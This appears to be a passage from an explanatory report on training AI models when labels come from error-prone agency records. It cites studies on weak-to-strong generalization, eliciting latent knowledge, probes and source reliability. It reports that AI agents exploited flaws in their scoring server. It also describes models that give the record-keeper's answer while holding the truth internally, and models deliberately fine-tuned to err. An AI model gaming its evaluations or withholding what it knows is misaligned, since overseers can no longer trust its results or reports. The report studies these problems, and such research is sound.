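Attributing a claim to a record doesn't require doubting it, which removes part of the disagreement. "The agency recorded an overpayment" casts no doubt on the record and is only two words longer than "she was overpaid". Doubt should have a specific reason, such as a rule known to produce errors, a missing reply that the agency counted as an admission, or a conflict with another record. Liu and boyd's proposal that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes also applies here. A clerk updating an address may need only the entry, but an official about to stop someone's benefits needs to know how the agency produced the entry.

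Developers publish behaviour guidelines, often called model specifications, but these are not always clear about how a model should resolve conflicts between goals such as helpfulness and caution. In a study described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers put more than 300,000 queries about conflicting values to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and found thousands of cases in which the specifications contradicted themselves or were open to different interpretations.

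A difficult case arises when the file gives no reason for doubt but the model has learned of one elsewhere. A model that has read about the Robodebt inquiry might recognise an averaged debt in a new file and mention that the method was unlawful. This would help a caseworker whose agency still averages income, but it could mislead one whose agency had already recalculated the debt from payslips and kept the old description in the file.

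## Training a model to report the fact when its labels are wrong

A language model can attribute a claim to the agency that made it, but an official deciding a case may still need to know whether the claim is true. Researchers have tried several ways to get a model to predict the fact when most of its labels come from the record. Because records alone cannot separate the true rate from the recording rate, every method needs either an assumption or some verified facts. Rotterdam and Oakland are hard cases for these methods because the errors there were systematic and few facts had been verified.

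### Estimating the hidden fact

The simplest statistical correction uses a noise model, an explicit assumption about how often records are wrong. A developer who knows the recording rate d and the false-entry rate f can rearrange the record equation to find the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the hypothetical groups A and B, 10 percent of people had committed fraud, but the recorded rates were 5.9 percent for A and 2.9 percent for B. If the developer uses the correct share of fraud that was recorded, 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B, the formula gives a fraud rate of 10 percent for both groups. If the developer assumes that share was 35 percent in both, the formula gives 14.4 percent for A and 5.6 percent for B, a wider gap than in the raw records.

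When the chance of a check varies from person to person, developers can use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing facts and refitting the model to those estimates. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, apply it to medical records that count patients as healthy if they never had a test. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict illness, using only patients who had the test.
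2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting the test, from medical details and group membership, such as race.
3. Keep the results of tested patients, and replace "healthy" with the first model's predicted probability for everyone else.
4. Retrain the first model on these labels, while lowering the estimates for untested patients, especially those whose characteristics usually lead to a test.
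5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The following example applies the same idea to benefit claimants whose files differ only by sex. For simplicity, it leaves out the lowering in step 4.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 100 | 100 |
| Checked | 80 | 20 |
| Fraud found | 16 | 4 |
| Recorded rate | 16% | 4% |
| Estimated fraud among the unchecked | 4 | 16 |
| Estimated true rate | 20% | 20% |

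The method fills in the missing information by assuming that people with the same file are equally likely to have committed fraud, whatever their sex and whether or not anyone checked them. If officials chose the 20 men because of suspicions they never wrote down, the other 80 might include only four cases of fraud. The men's true rate would then be 8 percent, but the data would look the same. In a real example from Guerdan and colleagues, social workers hear information about a child on the phone that a model never receives.

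Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients, including a group that was half as likely as the other to be ill but twice as likely to get the test. The method's median AUC, the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but its results varied more. Its lowest AUC in any simulation was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The simulations favoured the new method because they followed its assumptions.

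The second test used the hospital records of 5,301 patients, some of whom developed sepsis. About 90 percent had received the relevant test, so the researchers could hide results under invented testing policies and still know what they were. The method's AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full results, though neither predicted sepsis well.

In Rotterdam, anonymous tips would have violated the assumption, because a tip reflects something a neighbour noticed that is not in the recipient's file. The method would have treated the high success rate of tips as evidence about everyone with a similar file. Oakland's police data listed incidents but not the patrols that found nothing, so they had no equivalent of a negative test. The method also provides no information about people who have no chance of being checked, as Chang and Wiens acknowledge.

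*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes a different assumption for such people. It studies a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The outcome, whether the child was placed outside the home within two years, is available only for investigated calls. If staff almost never investigate a certain kind of call, the method assumes their judgment is right and records "no placement" for those calls.

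With real data on 47,305 children, the method made little difference to measured accuracy, partly because there were few kinds of call that staff consistently rejected. It helped much more with partly artificial data in which the staff were always right. But consistent decisions can also come from a shared prejudice, which the method would then turn into training labels. The researchers left this problem to later work.

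### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every available variable and let training determine which ones matter. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when labels are biased, adding a variable can improve a model's predictions of the record while worsening its predictions of the fact.

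Imagine two people with three past arrests each. One lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the other where they make one for a tenth. Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on offending, that the average person commits 10 offences per period, and that a person's offending tends to move halfway back towards this average in the next period.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
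|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Past offences | 6 | 30 |
| Expected future offences | 8 | 20 |
| Expected future arrests | 4 | 2 |

A model given past arrests and neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. If a court reads the score as a risk of offending, it will rank the two people in the wrong order. Without the neighbourhood data, the model gives both people the same score, which is still wrong but does less harm.

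Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, a developer should leave out a variable that, among otherwise similar people, is associated with more of the recorded outcome but less of the real one, or the reverse. If the label errors are purely random, extra variables generally help.

To apply the rule, a developer has to know how the variable relates to the fact. The researchers had arrest data on 25,918 people from a large US county but no data on their actual offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions. Leaving out location helped when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and did harm when they were sufficiently more likely to. The experiment cannot show which assumption is true.

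They had better evidence for a model that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need, because that dataset also recorded patients' later illnesses. A model with 128 variables on current health found more high-need patients than one with 150 variables that also included past costs and demographic details.

The drug survey suggests that location would fail this test in Oakland, but software that forecasts crime by place needs location. Rotterdam could have checked variables such as the language code against its random investigations if it had recorded which ones were random.

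Collecting more labels can also backfire. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) used census data in which far more men than women earned over $50,000, and constructed a "true" outcome that was equally common in both. An algorithm then chose up to 200 people to label, partly to reduce the model's gender gap. As the data grew, the gap in accuracy shrank when measured against the recorded labels but widened when measured against the constructed outcome. The recorded labels also made the model look less accurate for men, when it was actually less accurate for women. An agency in this position that had only the recorded labels would see its fairness tests improve while its model got worse.

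### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model can sometimes do better than the labels it learns from. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by having a small language model supervise a large one:

1. Train the small model on correct answers to a task.
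2. Have it label new cases, including some it gets wrong.
3. Train the large model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, for comparison.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered. If the small model is right 60 percent of the time, a copy of the large model trained on correct answers is right 80 percent of the time, and the large model trained on the small model's labels is right 70 percent of the time, the large model has recovered half the gap between 60 and 80.

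When trained on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. Recovery rose to nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for making confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. GPT-4 recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40 percent when the two models were closer in ability.

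GPT-4 could do this because it had already learned from its original training text much of what the tasks required. The labels mainly had to indicate which task to perform.

Systematic errors are harder to overcome than random ones. Suppose 20 percent of the labels in a fraud dataset are wrong. If the errors are random, about 80 percent of the labels for every kind of case are right, so a model that predicts the more common label for each kind will usually be correct. If all the errors are in cases involving people with weak Dutch, the model can fit them by learning a rule about language.

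Burns and colleagues tested this difference. In one experiment, the student model could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, because the supervisor used some of the same internal features. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers replaced these errors with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

Another experiment added the supervisor's answer, stated as an opinion, to every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to almost zero with ordinary training, and from about 80 percent to about 5 percent with the reward for confidence. A benefits file that contains the agency's own finding presents much the same problem, because the easiest way for a model to match the label is to copy the finding.

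Later research has confirmed the difficulty. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews studies in which student models still performed worse than models trained on correct labels and inherited their teachers' systematic mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical model of the problem, training on a weak supervisor's labels does not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

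Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) show in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that the student can also fail to improve on its teacher if a minority group's share of the training data differs between the two. Retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident helped in their experiments. Rotterdam had a large mismatch of this kind, since people under 27 were far rarer in its training data than among its welfare recipients.

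A developer with several weak supervisors also has to decide which to trust. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learned how much weight to give each supervisor without any information about their accuracy, and it usually gave the most weight to the best one. But Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this cannot always work. For a broad class of simple learners, they construct two situations in which the supervisors give the same labels, but the student should weight them differently in each. Disagreements between supervisors also can't reveal an error they all share. If most of them share an error, the accurate one might look unreliable, as when three benefit offices average income and a fourth checks payslips.

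Verified facts solve this problem, and the student may need fewer of them than its complexity would suggest. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, which is at most four with five supervisors. Rotterdam's random investigations could have provided a sample of verified facts, although investigators can also make mistakes.

The highest recovery rate so far comes from AI agents that searched for better training methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the performance gap between two small Qwen models in a week, and Claude agents then reached 97 percent in five more days for about $18,000. The agents could submit attempts to an evaluation server, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Scoring the attempts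 requires correct answers, so the agents had feedback that an agency with only its own records would lack. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in unexpected ways, and according to The Decoder's headline, the results "vanished in production".

None of this would have helped much with Rotterdam's table of 315 variables, because a language model's original training would not have taught it which residents had committed fraud. The method is more promising for written case files. A language model that had learned what fraud means from other text might detect that a file labelled "fraud" contains no evidence of intent. In Oakland, a stronger model could not have inferred unrecorded drug use from incident reports alone.

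### Reading a model's internal activity

When processing a file, a model might distinguish the fact from the record and still give the record as its answer. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described the problem of getting a model to report information it has but does not express, which they called eliciting latent knowledge.

The difficulty comes from grading a model's answers against records that may be wrong. Suppose an agency trains a model to answer "Was this person overpaid?" and marks each answer against its files. A model that works out whether the person was overpaid will lose marks wherever the files are wrong, so the marking favors a model that predicts what the record-keeper would write. Burns and colleagues discuss the same danger under the name "human simulator", a model that predicts what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

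Researchers have tried to get around this by training a probe, a simple formula for reading an answer from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They run statements that they know to be true or false through the model and find a weighted sum of the activations that separates the true statements from the false ones. They can then apply the probe to statements whose truth they do not know.

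Mallen and colleagues tested this approach on "quirky" language models, fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever a particular speaker appeared in the prompt. The models answered correctly in other contexts, so they still had the relevant information. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the main result, linear probes could recover correct answers from the models' activations even when the models answered incorrectly.

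This is the closest experimental parallel to an institutional fiction, with the speaker corresponding to the agency. But the researchers created the errors themselves and knew every correct answer. A model trained entirely on an agency's records may never have learned the truth in any context.

Follow-up work has extended the tests. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained with limited supervision work reasonably well on other kinds of questions. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona within the model that has access to the same internal activity and reports on it in words. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as one of its benchmarks and counts how often a method falsely detects hidden knowledge. Such a false alarm could lead a benefits agency to overturn a correct record.

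*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies errors closer to those in real records, because it uses Chinese models that their developers had already censored. The researchers compared ten instructions and every layer of the model to choose a probe. Such comparisons also need examples with known answers, so a project may need more verified facts than the probe's training set contains.

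The choice of examples matters as much as their number. Suppose the record matches the fact in 980 of 1,000 case files. If the agency labels the files with its own findings, a probe that detects the record will score 100 percent and one that detects the fact only 98 percent, so training will favour the wrong one. If the agency uses verified facts as labels, the scores are reversed. But only 20 files distinguish the two probes, and a small sample might include none of them. The agency would do better to verify extra files where it has reason to expect errors, such as those for debts based on averaged income.

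Rotterdam's model would have been a poor candidate for a probe. Its decision trees contained only patterns from the city's 315 variables and investigation results, so it held no other information about fraud for a probe to uncover. PredPol's formula also used only recorded crimes. A probe might help with a language model that reads full case files, if evidence elsewhere in a file contradicts the agency's finding.

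### Teaching a model which sources to trust

If some sources are consistently more accurate than others, a model might learn to rely on them more, but ordinary training text makes this difficult. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers usually train language models on documents without information about their origin, so the models have to distinguish sources mainly by style. A false finding in an official letter has the same style as a correct one.

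*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model could learn from training which statements were reliable. The researchers replaced the names of well-known people with random strings, then trained a model on statements about who each string stood for, along with questions and answers about those people. Statements with one marker agreed with the answers, and statements with another did not. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same markers but no questions, and it later relied more on those with the reliable marker.

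The result is notable because Slocum and colleagues found that written warnings did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims. In the marker experiment, the model had already learned which marker went with accurate statements, but this was possible only because the questions had correct answers and each marker consistently indicated whether a statement was accurate.

Michigan's review of MiDAS could have provided similar training data. It found a much higher error rate in fully automated fraud findings than in those with some human involvement. If each finding were marked to show how the agency made it, a model could learn from the reviewed cases to rely less on the automated ones. The marker still would not show which of the automated findings were right.

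Other researchers attach source information to ordinary training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address at the start of the text, then removes the addresses for the last 10 percent of training so that the model also works without them. This made training more efficient for models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Adding an address to a prompt could also steer the model's answers.

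In tests with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that the approach improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones, where the model had too little context to work out what kind of document it was reading. A web address shows where a document appeared, which may not be where it came from. Waight and colleagues, for example, found Chinese state media text spread across other sites. Learning how an agency writes also does not teach a model when the agency is wrong.

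A model may follow an unreliable source even after being told accurately how reliable it is. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates misjudging a source from failing to act on a correct judgement, and *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives an example of the second fault. Two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's answer and being told how often that predictor was right. When the stated accuracy was 25 percent, the level of chance, the predictor's answer was worthless, and when it was 0 percent, the answer should have counted as evidence against that option. The models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. A caseworker therefore can't assume that a model will discount a finding just because the prompt describes it as unreliable.

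Rotterdam's training labels all came from the city, so marking their source would have been useless. The city would have needed to mark whether each case began with a tip, a themed investigation or a random draw, and to verify some cases of each kind. In Oakland, the forecasts would have been skewed even if every incident in the police data had been accurate, because the main problem was drug use that police had not recorded. A model that learns which entries are reliable can discount the false ones, but it would still have no record of that drug use.
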